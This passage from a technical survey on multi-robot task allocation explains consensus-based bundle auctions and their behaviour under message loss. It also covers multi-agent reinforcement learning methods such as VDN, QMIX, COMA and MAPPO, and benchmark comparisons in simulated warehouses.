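| Round 1, exchange | Releases P and Q | Keeps P and Q | P: Y with 18; Q: Y with 9 |
| Round 2, build | Q for 15 | No change | The robots disagree about Q |
| Round 2, exchange | Keeps Q | Releases Q | P: Y with 18; Q: X with 15 |

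X initially bids only 7 for Q because it plans to visit P first, reaching P after 4 minutes and Q after another 9. After losing P, it can drive straight to Q in 5 minutes, so it bids 15 and wins. Y then drops Q but keeps P, because it chose P first and its bid for P did not depend on Q.

The release also matters when no other robot has contested the later task. If Y had room for only one task, X would have lost only P, and its 7 would still be the highest bid for Q. If X left that bid in place, a third robot 10 minutes from Q could win Q with a bid of 10, although X could get there in 5 minutes. Johnson and colleagues justify the release on the grounds that bids on later tasks would otherwise stay too low.

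In other problems the old bid would be too favorable. In the earlier corridor auction, robot X bid only 2 units of travel for Q because it had already won P. If X lost P but kept that bid, it would still beat robot Y for Q, even though Y was closer.

### The guarantees and their conditions

Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA ends with a conflict-free assignment, in which no two robots hold the same task. The proof requires a connected network, where a message can get from any robot to any other, either directly or through other robots. It therefore doesn't cover a team that has split into groups with no contact, because each group would pick its own winner for the same task. It also doesn't cover robots that are nominally connected but whose link keeps losing necessary messages.

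Another condition is that marginal gains diminish, meaning that a robot's other tasks never make a task more valuable to it. Without this condition, the auction can run forever. Suppose P and Q together are worth 15 points to either robot, but alone they are worth 5 and 4 to X, and 4 and 5 to Y. X takes P for 5 and then bids 10 for Q, while Y takes Q for 5 and then bids 10 for P. After they exchange bids, each robot has lost its first task and has to release its second as well. If the robots follow the same rules, they are back in this position three rounds later.

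The condition excludes many ordinary jobs. For example, if robots bid by extra distance, visiting two neighbouring shelves breaks the condition, because the first visit reduces the extra distance to the second. CBBA also assumes that the team's score is the sum of the robots' separate scores, and that each robot's score depends only on its own tasks, so the basic algorithm doesn't handle dependencies between robots' schedules.

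The number of rounds also has a limit. Let D be the network's diameter, the largest number of hops a message needs between any two robots. If the robots exchange messages in synchronised rounds over a network that does not change, CBBA finishes within

D × min(number of tasks, number of robots × maximum bundle length)

rounds. Four robots in a line have a diameter of 3. With ten tasks and up to three tasks each, they need at most 3 × 10 = 30 rounds. The reasoning is simple. When gains diminish, no later bid can beat the highest bid on any task, and that bid reaches every robot within D rounds. The assignment is then fixed, and the same argument applies to the highest bid among the tasks that remain.

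CBBA settles assignments from the highest bid down, so it produces the same result as a central greedy rule. Its total value is therefore at least half of the optimum if gains diminish and the robots have consistent information. A robot with an outdated map may bid 15 for a task that is worth only 5 to it. The auction still ends without a conflict, because the robots only have to agree on which bid is highest, but the guarantee on value no longer holds.

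Typical results are much better than half the optimal score. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which CBBA reached 93% of the optimum. But a guarantee about the score only loosely limits travel. Suppose a set of visits is worth 100 points and the shortest routes subtract 10, for a net score of 90. Routes that subtract 55 would leave 45 points, which still meets the guarantee even though they involve more than five times the necessary driving.

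*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) compared CBBA's total travel with the shortest possible in 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots. The median ratio of shortest possible travel to CBBA's was 81–84%, so CBBA's routes were typically about a fifth longer than necessary, even though every robot could communicate with every other. The paper's algorithm lets robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks, and its median ratio was about 97%. Most of CBBA's extra travel therefore came from bidding on tasks one at a time, and an auctioneer using the same bids would not have removed it.

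### Dropping the common clock

CBBA's exchange phase needs all robots to take part in the same round, which is hard to arrange without a central node. Johnson and colleagues report that when a shared heartbeat started each round, long rounds left the robots idle part of the time. When the rounds were short, some robots missed them, which had the same effect as a network whose links kept changing. They also report that if every robot waited to hear from all the others, a single dropped connection could delay the whole team.

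Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each robot build its bundle and process messages on its own schedule. Every bid has a timestamp, and the receiver follows a table of rules that covers each combination of its own record and the sender's. If both robots list themselves as the winner, the higher bid wins, and a tie goes to the robot with the lower number. If both list the sender, the newer record replaces the older. If each lists the other, the receiver clears its entry and passes the message on so that other robots can resolve the conflict.

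The rules also specify when a robot should stay silent. In one test with eight agents and 35 tasks, the agents sent 956 messages, nearly all in the first tenth of a second, and then went quiet without needing an announcement that the auction was over. But when a new task appeared every 50 milliseconds, the network was almost never quiet, even though most agents were not involved in the dispute over the latest task.

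Johnson and colleagues therefore had each agent judge for itself when its plan had settled. If no relevant message arrives within a set time, the agent assumes it has reached agreement with the others. The researchers found that the right waiting time hardly varied with the number of agents or tasks, though they warned that it might differ on a network with other constraints. On a poor network, an agent that receives nothing cannot tell whether its teammates agree or their objections were lost. Sending only new information makes this worse, because an agent that misses a message may not get a second copy.

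### How lost messages duplicate work

A lost message can cause duplicate work. If it contained a higher bid, two robots may each continue to list themselves as the winner of the same task. If it reported that a task was finished, a teammate may drive to a place that another robot has already visited.

In the extreme case, two robots have no communication link. In *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints*, Mendoza, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones based at five depots in San Francisco. When two depots could not communicate, their drones sometimes chose the same package, and neither drone could discover this until one of them reached the address.

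Instead of using CBBA, each of their drones chose the package that would add most to the deliveries expected from the drones it could observe. For one step of such choices, the researchers guarantee that the team achieves at least 1/(α + 1) of the best possible value, where α is roughly the number of depots in the largest group with no links between them. The guarantee is a half when all five depots are linked to each other (α = 1) and falls to a sixth when all five are isolated (α = 5).

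The measured losses were far smaller. Removing one link reduced the value achieved by about 2% compared with full communication. Depots connected in a ring or through a single hub achieved 91–94% of the full-communication value, and isolated depots achieved about 87%. Isolated depots still deliver most packages because duplication only affects the areas that more than one depot serves.

Links that drop some messages are more common than links that are missing. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six non-learning allocators under such conditions. Four simulated robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. The study tested every allocator on the same 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions, for a total of 112,500 core simulations. One condition had perfect delivery. The other 24 combined eight severity levels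 with three patterns of loss: independent losses, losses in bursts, and losses that grew with distance.

CBAA and ACBBA were two of the six. The other four work as follows:

- Performance impact (PI) resembles ACBBA, but robots compare how much each task adds to a route's cost, and a robot that loses a task drops only that one.
- Hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC) has each robot plan for itself and for the teammates whose behaviour it can predict. The robot keeps its own part of the plan and uses messages to correct disagreements.
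- DMCHBA puts a solver on every robot. Each robot uses the Hungarian method to compute the assignment for the whole team from the information it has, then follows its own part.
- The decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA) has each robot keep a set of complete team plans, improve them by random changes and recombination, and exchange the results.

In the table below, travel is the average number of grid steps over the 24 conditions with losses. The last three columns come from a separate test, in which the robots stood still and had up to 500 rounds to agree on a complete plan. Lott and Honary counted a plan as stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. They left CBAA out of this test because its robots plan only one task at a time.

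| Allocator | Longest route | Total travel | Stable plans out of 100, no loss | Stable plans out of 100, half of messages lost | Median computing time, no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | – | – | – |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 98 | 9 | 87 ms |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 70 | 3 | 166 ms |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 100 | 100 | 53 ms |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 5 ms |
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 100 | 4 | 1,346 ms |

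The best allocator depends on the goal. If the team wants to finish early, the longest route any robot takes should be short, and DGA and DMCHBA did best on this measure. HIPC and DGA had by far the least total travel, partly because they gave more of the work to fewer robots. Duplicate visits explain some of the differences. With the settings for low total travel, DGA made 1.15 duplicate visits per mission, HIPC made 1.28, and PI made 3.41, roughly one for every three targets.

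The algorithms differed more in stability. With half the messages lost, ACBBA reached a conflict-free plan in 35 of 100 trials but kept it in only 9. DGA produced a complete plan in only 5 trials, because a robot could not use a teammate's plan until every fragment of it had arrived. DMCHBA and HIPC were stable in every trial at every level of message loss tested.

DMCHBA's perfect score follows from the design of the test. All robots knew every target and every starting position at the start, so each could compute the same answer without sending allocation messages, and message loss could not affect the result. HIPC had a similar advantage, since good predictions leave less for messages to correct. DMCHBA's approach works only if every robot starts with the same information, but a moving robot has to learn from messages where its teammates are and which targets they have visited. Under those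 conditions, DMCHBA made 1.71 duplicate visits per mission, compared with 1.35 for HIPC and DGA with settings meant to shorten the longest route.

The computing times also depend on the test. With 50 targets and no losses, ACBBA took a median of 310 seconds to settle a complete plan, against 0.15 seconds for DMCHBA. During missions with 50 targets, ACBBA was faster, using 0.26 seconds of computing in total against 0.96 for DMCHBA. This is probably mainly because ACBBA's robots planned only two targets ahead during missions, whereas the first test let them plan for all 50. DGA was slow in missions too, taking 9.6 seconds for ten targets and 37 for 50. All these times come from Python programs on one laptop, so the large ratios are more informative than the exact values.

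### Why long plans suffer most

How far ahead a robot should plan depends on how reliably the network delivers messages. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) varied the maximum bundle length from 1 to 12 for ACBBA, PI and HIPC. It tested them on 300 ten-target layouts, once with perfect delivery and once with a 25% chance that a message would fail to reach any given receiver.

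With perfect delivery, all three allocators had their lowest total travel at a limit of 12. Compared with a limit of 1, total travel fell by 19% for ACBBA, 23% for PI and 32% for HIPC, because a robot that plans far ahead can collect neighbouring targets in one trip. But the work was divided less evenly. The longest route grew by 46%, 94% and 68% respectively, so the team finished later.

With a quarter of the messages lost, the best limit for total travel fell from 12 to 2 for both ACBBA and PI. Compared with a limit of 2, a limit of 12 raised total travel by 14.4% for ACBBA and 7.2% for PI, and made the longest route 30% and 42% longer, respectively. Raising ACBBA's limit from 1 to 12 cut total travel from 81 steps to 66 when every message arrived, but increased it from about 97 steps to about 108 when a quarter were lost.

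The researchers' explanation is that a long bundle contains more commitments that can go out of date. Each task in a robot's bundle is a claim that its teammates must know about. A robot with two tasks soon replaces both claims, while a robot with ten has claims on targets that it won't reach for a long time. If a message about one of these claims gets lost, a teammate may plan a trip to the same target, or avoid it because of a claim that the first robot has since dropped. Each robot then plans the rest of its route based on the error.

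The comparison between allocators suggests that CBBA's release rule, which makes a robot that loses one task drop all the later tasks in its bundle, does not explain the fall in the best bundle limit. PI drops only the lost task, and its best limit still fell to 2. HIPC does release later tasks, but it did best with long bundles, with nearly the same total travel at limits of 8 and 12 and more at shorter limits. Unlike in the other allocators, each robot in HIPC works out part of its teammates' plans for itself and so depends less on every message arriving. This fits the explanation about outdated commitments, although the study did not count such commitments directly.

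The shift is well supported within the simulation. Lott and Honary repeatedly chose the best limits on 270 layouts and tested them on the other 30. They chose a limit of 12 without losses and 2 with them in 498 of 500 repetitions for ACBBA and in all 500 for PI. Smaller experiments with five and twenty targets showed the same shift. The study covers only one rate of independent losses and a team of four identical robots, so 2 should not be taken as a general setting. An engineer who tunes a team on a good network should tune it again on the network it will use.

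Removing the central node moves the risk to the network and to disagreements between the robots' records. People can quickly notice when a crashed auctioneer stops handing out tasks, but two robots with conflicting records both keep working, each with a complete table that lists it as the winner of the same task. In Lott and Honary's benchmark, these conflicts only wasted travel, because the robots avoided collisions by announcing each move in advance and the simulator never dropped those announcements. A real radio link could lose both the announcements and the bids.

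## Training agents to coordinate themselves

The auctions described so far depend on messages between robots. Learned coordination instead relies on agents whose policies are already compatible when they start work. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that led to more reward.

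### The problem the agents have to solve

The standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato defines it by these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability that a joint action (one action per agent) turns one state into another;
- a reward for each state and joint action, shared by the whole team;
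- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each observation after a given joint action and new state;
- a horizon H, which is the number of steps, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In a warehouse, the state would include every robot's position and every open task, while one robot's observation might cover only the nearest aisle. The agents share a single reward, so their goals are identical and any conflict between them is miscoordination. A solution is a joint policy, and the best one has the highest expected total reward. In the formulas below, hᵢ is agent i's history and aᵢ is its action.

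Finding the best joint policy exactly is intractable because the number of candidates grows so quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. Over five steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so each agent has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible policies. Two agents have 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, joint policies. A sixth step raises this to about 10³⁸.

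In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. NP-hardness alone would not guarantee this. The problem would be much easier if every agent could observe the full state, because a designer could compute the best joint action for each state and give each agent its part. With partial observations, researchers settle for policies that are good but not provably the best.

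### Why agents struggle to learn separately

The simplest approach is to let each agent learn as if it were alone. In independent Q-learning (IQL), agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here r is the team's reward, hᵢ′ is the agent's new history, the maximum is over its next actions, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the agent expected.

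A small game shows one obstacle. In each round, two agents each choose task A or task B at the same time. The team earns 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. The round ends after that choice, so each agent's estimate of an action's value moves towards the average reward for that action. For agent 1, the average reward for A is the share of rounds in which agent 2 chooses B.

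Suppose both agents now choose A in 90% of rounds and try B in the rest. Each learns that A earns 0.1 on average and B earns 0.9, so both switch to B. That makes A the better choice, and both may switch back. Each agent's estimates were correct until its teammate changed its behavior. Researchers call this problem nonstationarity, and it is why IQL may never settle.

Stored experience can make the problem worse. Deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network for their estimates, normally store past episodes and learn from random samples of them. Amato reports that early multi-agent versions did better without this memory. Each agent drew different episodes from its own store, so teammates were not learning from the same events. One fix is to have all agents draw the same episode and time step.

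Another fix is to make the agents optimistic. Suppose two robots can lift a crate together, but a robot that lifts alone drops it. Early in training, most attempts to lift fail because the partner is randomly trying something else. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a larger learning rate α when the bracket in the update is positive than when it is negative, so failures caused by a partner lower the estimated value of a good action less. However, an optimistic agent may also overvalue an action that succeeded by luck.

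The other obstacle is credit assignment, working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. Suppose R1 and R2 each deliver one parcel while R3 drives in circles. All three robots receive the team's reward of 2, so R3's estimate of the value of driving in circles goes up. A difference reward solves this by giving each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without it. R1 and R2 then receive 1 each, and R3 receives nothing. But a real team cannot observe what it would have earned without each agent.

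### The symmetry problem

Even with perfect estimates, identical agents may not know how to divide tasks among themselves. Suppose three identical agents each choose one of three tasks at random. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations, and the agents all choose different tasks in only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, or about 22%. For ten agents and ten tasks, the chance that they all choose different tasks is about 1 in 2,756.

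If three agents share one policy and have seen the same things, more training cannot raise the chance that they all choose different tasks above 2/9. If the policy picks the three tasks with probabilities p, q and s, this chance is 6pqs, which is largest when each probability is one third. Any preference for one task makes collisions more likely, because all three agents share it.

To do better, the agents need something that distinguishes them. Robots in different places have different observations, so even a shared policy can send each to a different task. When agents share a neural network, designers often add an identifying number to each agent's input. Agents with separate policies can instead learn different behaviors.

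Separate policies still have to match. The two-task game has two perfect solutions, because either agent can take A while the other takes B. If each agent has learned only that both tasks can lead to a reward of 1, both may choose the same task. In distributed Q-learning, an early method by Lauer and Riedmiller, each agent also stores the action that produced its best result. Both agents store their actions from the same successful round, so the stored actions form one of the two solutions.

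### Splitting the team's value into parts

CTDE addresses these obstacles during training, which usually takes place in a simulator. Each agent acts only on its own history, but the learning program records all the agents' histories and actions, the team's reward and sometimes the true state. It uses these records to evaluate the joint action and then adjusts each agent's network.

In one family of methods, the program learns a value for the joint action and splits it among the agents. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a sum:

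Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

where h and a are the joint history and joint action. The program adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce the squared error

(r + γ Σᵢ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ))²

A sum is largest when every part is largest, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others. For ten robots with five actions each, this means comparing 50 numbers instead of nearly ten million joint actions.

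The sum cannot describe the two-task game. An exact fit would need Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) = 0 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) = 0, so the four numbers would add up to 0. It would also need Q₁(A) + Q₂(B) = 1 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(A) = 1, so the same numbers would add up to 2. If all four pairs are equally common in the training data, the fit with the smallest squared error gives every pair a value of 0.5. Each agent then values A and B equally. If the agents break ties at random, they succeed half the time, and if both default to the first task on the list, they always fail.

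This result depends on the data. Suppose that agent 1 chooses A in 90% of rounds and agent 2 independently chooses B in 90%. The best sums are then 0.98 for (A, B), 0.18 for each collision and −0.62 for (B, A). The value for (B, A) is far too low, since that pair also earns 1, but each agent now prefers the action it already chose most often, and together those actions solve the task. VDN can therefore preserve a convention that arises by chance during training.

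QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q(h, a) ≈ f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)), where f never decreases when any Qᵢ increases

A function with this property is monotone. A small neural network called the mixing network computes f, and its weights cannot be negative, which makes f monotone. The weights can depend on the simulator's true state, so the mixture can change with the situation. As with VDN, each agent's own best action is also its part of the best joint action under f.

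A monotone mixture can't represent the two-task game exactly either. If Q₁(A) is at least as large as Q₁(B), then (A, A) must be worth at least as much as (B, A), but the true rewards are 0 and 1. If Q₁(B) is larger, the same problem arises with (B, B) and (A, B). Unlike the sum, however, the mixture can rank one good pair first even when all four pairs are equally common:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True reward | Best sum (VDN) | A best monotone mixture (QMIX) |
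|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The total squared error is 1 for the sum and 0.67 for the mixture. Another mixture, which favours (B, A), has the same error as the first, so the random start of training can determine which one the agents learn. Either way, both agents learn their parts of the same solution because the program trains their networks jointly.

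The mixture can also rank a bad joint action first. Suppose each of two robots can lift a crate or do one of two minor jobs. The team earns 8 if both lift, −20 if only one does and 0 otherwise. If all nine combinations of actions are equally common, the best monotone mixture that ranks joint lifting first has a total squared error of 800, while the best that ranks the minor jobs first has an error of 627. Training on squared error therefore favours the second mixture, and the robots earn 0 instead of 8. Lifting is good only if the other robot lifts at the same moment, and Amato notes that QMIX should fail when agents' choices depend on one another in this way.

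Later methods loosen this restriction. Weighted QMIX gives some joint actions more weight in the error, so the fit can be accurate for the best joint action even if it is poor for the others. In principle, some set of weights always lets the agents recover the best policy, but the program has to estimate those weights without knowing that policy. QPLEX can represent any joint value whose best joint action consists of the agents' individual best actions. Amato points out that common implementations lose some of this generality when the agents see only part of the world, because the weights in these implementations depend on the current state and not on the agents' histories.

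### Judging each agent's action with a central critic

Another family of methods trains two kinds of network. An actor is an agent's policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of each action aᵢ given the agent's history hᵢ. A critic estimates future reward, and the program uses these estimates to adjust the actors. A centralized critic takes in the whole team's histories or actions, while each actor still uses only its own history.

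In the basic version, the program changes actor i in the direction

Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

averaged over many steps, where ∇ log πᵢ is the change in the network's parameters that makes the action more likely. Actions with high values thus become more likely relative to the others.

In the two-task game, these gradual changes can break the symmetry. Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses A and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which rises with p at a rate of 1 − 2q. At p = q = 0.5, neither agent gains by changing. But if q slips to 0.4 by chance, agent 1 gains by choosing A more often, and agent 2 then gains by choosing B more often. The small difference grows until the agents have divided the tasks. If the two agents share one policy and nothing distinguishes them, p always equals q, and the expected reward 2p(1 − p) cannot exceed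 0.5.

MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies a centralized critic to continuous actions such as steering angles. Each actor outputs one exact action, μᵢ(hᵢ), and the program adjusts it in the direction

∇μᵢ(hᵢ) × ∂Q(h, a)/∂aᵢ

The second factor shows whether the team's value would rise if agent i steered slightly further left or right while the others kept their actions. Lowe and colleagues also designed the method for competing agents, each with its own critic.

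COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the critic to assign credit. It compares the action an agent took with the average of what the agent might have done, keeping its teammates' actions fixed:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(h, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum is over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The subtracted term is the counterfactual baseline, and the result is the agent's advantage.

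Suppose both agents in the two-task game choose at random, and agent 1 takes A while agent 2 takes B, earning a reward of 1. With agent 2 still on B, the reward would be 1 if agent 1 took A and 0 if it took B, so agent 1's baseline is 0.5 and its advantage is +0.5. If both take A, agent 1's advantage is −0.5. A third agent whose actions have no effect would have an advantage of 0 even when the team earns 1, because its baseline always equals the actual value. The method thus approximates a difference reward without rerunning the episode, if the critic's estimates are accurate.

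MAPPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, does not calculate a separate counterfactual for each agent. Its centralized critic estimates the team's future reward V(h), and the advantage is A = r + γV(h′) − V(h), which is positive when a step went better than expected. MAPPO limits how far each update can change a policy. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the program maximises

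min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.6 improves this score, but going further gains nothing. Small steps are especially useful in a team because every change to one policy also changes the problem that the other agents are learning to solve.

### What remains after training

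During execution, each agent keeps only one network, its own Qᵢ in VDN and QMIX and its own actor in the other methods. It no longer needs the mixing network, the critic, the true state or its teammates' histories, so the team can act without messages or an allocator.

Trained agents also have no constraint like the one in the assignment problem, where the x values for each task must add up to 1, so two agents can still choose the same task if their observations are misleading or if training never covered the situation. Their conventions also depend on familiar partners.

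| Method | Introduced | Used only in training | Position by the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 2017 | The sum of the agents' values | Common baseline; newer methods often do better |
| MADDPG | 2017 | A critic that takes in all agents' actions | No longer widely used |
| QMIX | 2018 | The mixing network, usually with the true state | Still a regular comparison; QPLEX often does better |
| COMA | 2018 | A critic with a counterfactual baseline | Influential but not widely used |
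| MAPPO | 2022 | A critic that estimates the team's future reward | Very popular and strong on standard tests |

Some newer methods keep part of the coordination at run time. The multi-agent transformer, from 2022, chooses actions one agent at a time, basing each action on the ones already chosen. In the two-task game, the second agent would take the task the first left. Choosing in sequence also avoids comparing all joint actions. But as Amato notes, the method requires central execution or communication, even though researchers often describe it as a CTDE method.

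### Does central training help?

Central information during training does not guarantee better coordination. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that actor-critic methods with centralized and with separate critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. They often perform similarly in practice. A separate critic may lag behind teammates that keep changing, while a centralized critic is harder to learn for a large team and its estimates vary with everything the other agents do. Independent PPO (IPPO), which resembles MAPPO but gives the critic only one agent's history, typically matches MAPPO on standard tests. However, IPPO is not fully independent as usually implemented, because the agents share one network.

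Giving the critic the wrong central information can harm learning. Many designers give it the true state instead of the agents' histories. Amato shows the flaw with a problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. The true state is just whether the tiger is on the left or the right, so a critic that uses only the state gives the same estimate whether the agents have heard ten clues or none. Its estimates therefore show no benefit from listening, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that uses both the state and the histories avoids this error.

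*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) tested a simpler form of central learning, with tables instead of neural networks. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, and the researchers trained ten runs of each main condition for 200,000 episodes. The central learner kept one table of values for all 25 joint actions of a two-agent team. Its predators took longer to catch their prey than independent learners did and were no more coordinated by direct measures, such as how often they flanked the prey.

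Part of the reason was that each agent averaged the table's values over everything its partner might do and then chose its own best action. In the two-task game, the average is 0.5 for both tasks, so even a perfect table gives the agents no reason to prefer either one. When both predators instead followed the best joint action in the table, capture time fell by 42% in one setting, a 5×5 grid with faster prey and no stamina limit. This did not help on an 8×8 grid, because in most cases the agents had never tried the best joint action.

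On the larger grid, the default rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions also determined which method performed better. A fixed rule can act as an unintended convention, so researchers may credit a learning method with coordination that the rule produced. The study did not test VDN or QMIX, so it does not settle the case for either. Teamwork was optional in the task, because one predator could catch prey alone.

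### Equal scores with different amounts of conflict

Researchers usually compare trained teams by their return, the total reward in an episode. A team can have a high return and still duplicate a lot of work. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces STAT, a test environment for measuring this duplication. Its agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them, and must finish each one before choosing another. All agents can see the full state, and they never block one another on the way.

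STAT settles conflicts with a fixed external rule. If several agents select the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others stay idle for one step. The task is then removed from the list of options. In the example where three robots choose task A, two would wait for one step instead of making a wasted trip. STAT therefore tests learned choices combined with a simple external rule that makes the final assignment binding.

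The researchers compared nine learning methods in nine configurations, with 3 to 9 agents and 6 to 100 tasks, and trained each with five random seeds. One method, which learned a value for every joint action, was practical only in the three smallest configurations. This left 276 comparisons between two methods in the same configuration.

In 121 of these pairs, the average returns differed by at most 1%. Yet in 31 of them, one method had at least twice as many assignment conflicts as the other, and in 38, one method left agents idle at least twice as often as the other. With five agents and 100 tasks, for example, IQL had an average return of 6,106 and MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, had 6,090. But IQL had 0.101 contested tasks per decision point, about six times MAA2C's 0.016.

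The outside rule probably explains much of this. An agent that loses a clash wastes one step, while crossing a grid 50 squares wide can take many. Without such a rule, the same choices could send several agents across the grid to the same task, and the returns might differ much more.

The 121 pairs are also not independent. MAPPO and IPPO had identical average returns in seven of the nine configurations, probably because a centralized critic adds nothing when every agent already sees the full state. Many comparisons therefore appear twice. Even so, differences as large as the one between IQL and MAA2C are well outside the reported uncertainty.

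Adding agents tended to increase conflict. On the largest grid with 25 tasks, going from five agents to nine raised MAA2C's conflicts per decision point from 0.074 to 0.148. With 80% more agents, the team completed tasks only 54% faster. Conflict could have reduced the gain, but so could longer trips and a shortage of tasks near the end.

Cardei and colleagues then tested whether a penalty would teach the agents to avoid clashes. With five agents and 12 tasks, they subtracted one point from the training reward for every agent that lost a clash. They retrained QMIX, IQL and FDQN, a central learner that also chooses all the agents' actions at execution.

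| Method | Fall in conflict rate | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for every method. Conflicts remained even with the central learner. The credit assignment problem could explain the order of the methods, since an independent learner cannot easily tell which teammate's choice caused a conflict, but the experiment did not test this. The penalty was also small compared with the roughly 30 points earned for completing a task early in an episode. A larger penalty might have removed more conflicts, but it might also have made the agents too cautious where they are free to do nothing.

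A warehouse simulation shows why a low conflict rate can mislead. Four robots had to carry shelves through shared aisles, and the researchers measured how often another robot or an obstacle blocked a forward move. Only 0.16% of forward moves failed with MAPPO, compared with 2.27% with IPPO. But the MAPPO team averaged just 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team averaged 2.7. MAPPO's robots rarely got in one another's way because they delivered almost nothing. The researchers used standard settings for both methods without tuning them for the warehouse, so the result is better evidence about the conflict measure than about MAPPO's potential.

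## Robot teams: assigned, trained and mixed systems compared

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared learning methods with one another. To choose between training a team and giving it an allocator, an engineer needs tests in which both do the same job. Several such tests exist for simulated robots, but they disagree. Trained agents clearly beat industry rules in one set of warehouses, and a trained assigner narrowly lost to simple rules in another. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison. A fair one meets five conditions:

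- **Equal communication.** If trained agents receive every teammate's position and destination, the allocator should receive them too.
- **Equal knowledge.** Training teaches agents about typical delays and demand. An allocator whose cost table omits these has a handicap unrelated to who makes the decisions.
- **Tuned baselines.** Someone should adjust the allocator as carefully as the learner, and for the same goal. A solver that minimises total travel may do badly if the test measures finishing time.
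- **Tests outside the training range.** These include new layouts, team sizes and patterns of demand.
- **The same controllers underneath.** If one system also has a better path planner, the result reveals little about task allocation.

### Order-picking against industry rules

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, 2022) trained teams to collect orders in simulated warehouses. Most of the researchers work at Dematic, a warehouse-automation company. In one simulator, vehicles drive to item locations, where simulated human pickers load the goods. In the other, picker robots load whole storage containers onto vehicles, which take them to workstations staffed by people. In both, a vehicle and a picker must meet, while workers of the same kind should spread out.

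A trained manager assigns each worker a zone, such as an aisle, and the worker's trained policy chooses a location in that zone. The researchers trained the manager and workers together for 10,000 episodes to raise the pick rate, the number of order lines (each an item and the quantity required) completed per hour. The rest of the system stayed fixed. A standard shortest-path algorithm, A*, planned the routes, and masks removed unsuitable options. When vehicles worked with human pickers, for example, each vehicle could choose only locations that held goods from its own order.

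The baselines were three hand-written rules. Under Follow Me, each picker leads a group of vehicles along a short route past all the items they need. Under Pick, Don't Move, each picker stays in one zone and serves the vehicles that arrive. Dematic uses both of these rules. The third rule, Closest Task Assignment, sends the nearest vehicle to each requested container. The researchers defined it for the simulator with picker robots.

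| Warehouse | Pickers, vehicles | Best rule | Best trained team without a manager | Best trained team with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pickers, small | 4, 8 | 901 | 1,053 | 1,031 |
| Human pickers, medium | 6, 12 | 1,098 | 1,206 | 1,242 |
| Human pickers, large | 8, 16 | 1,230 | 1,264 | 1,371 |
| Human pickers, two linked halls | 4, 16 | 677 | 740 | 804 |
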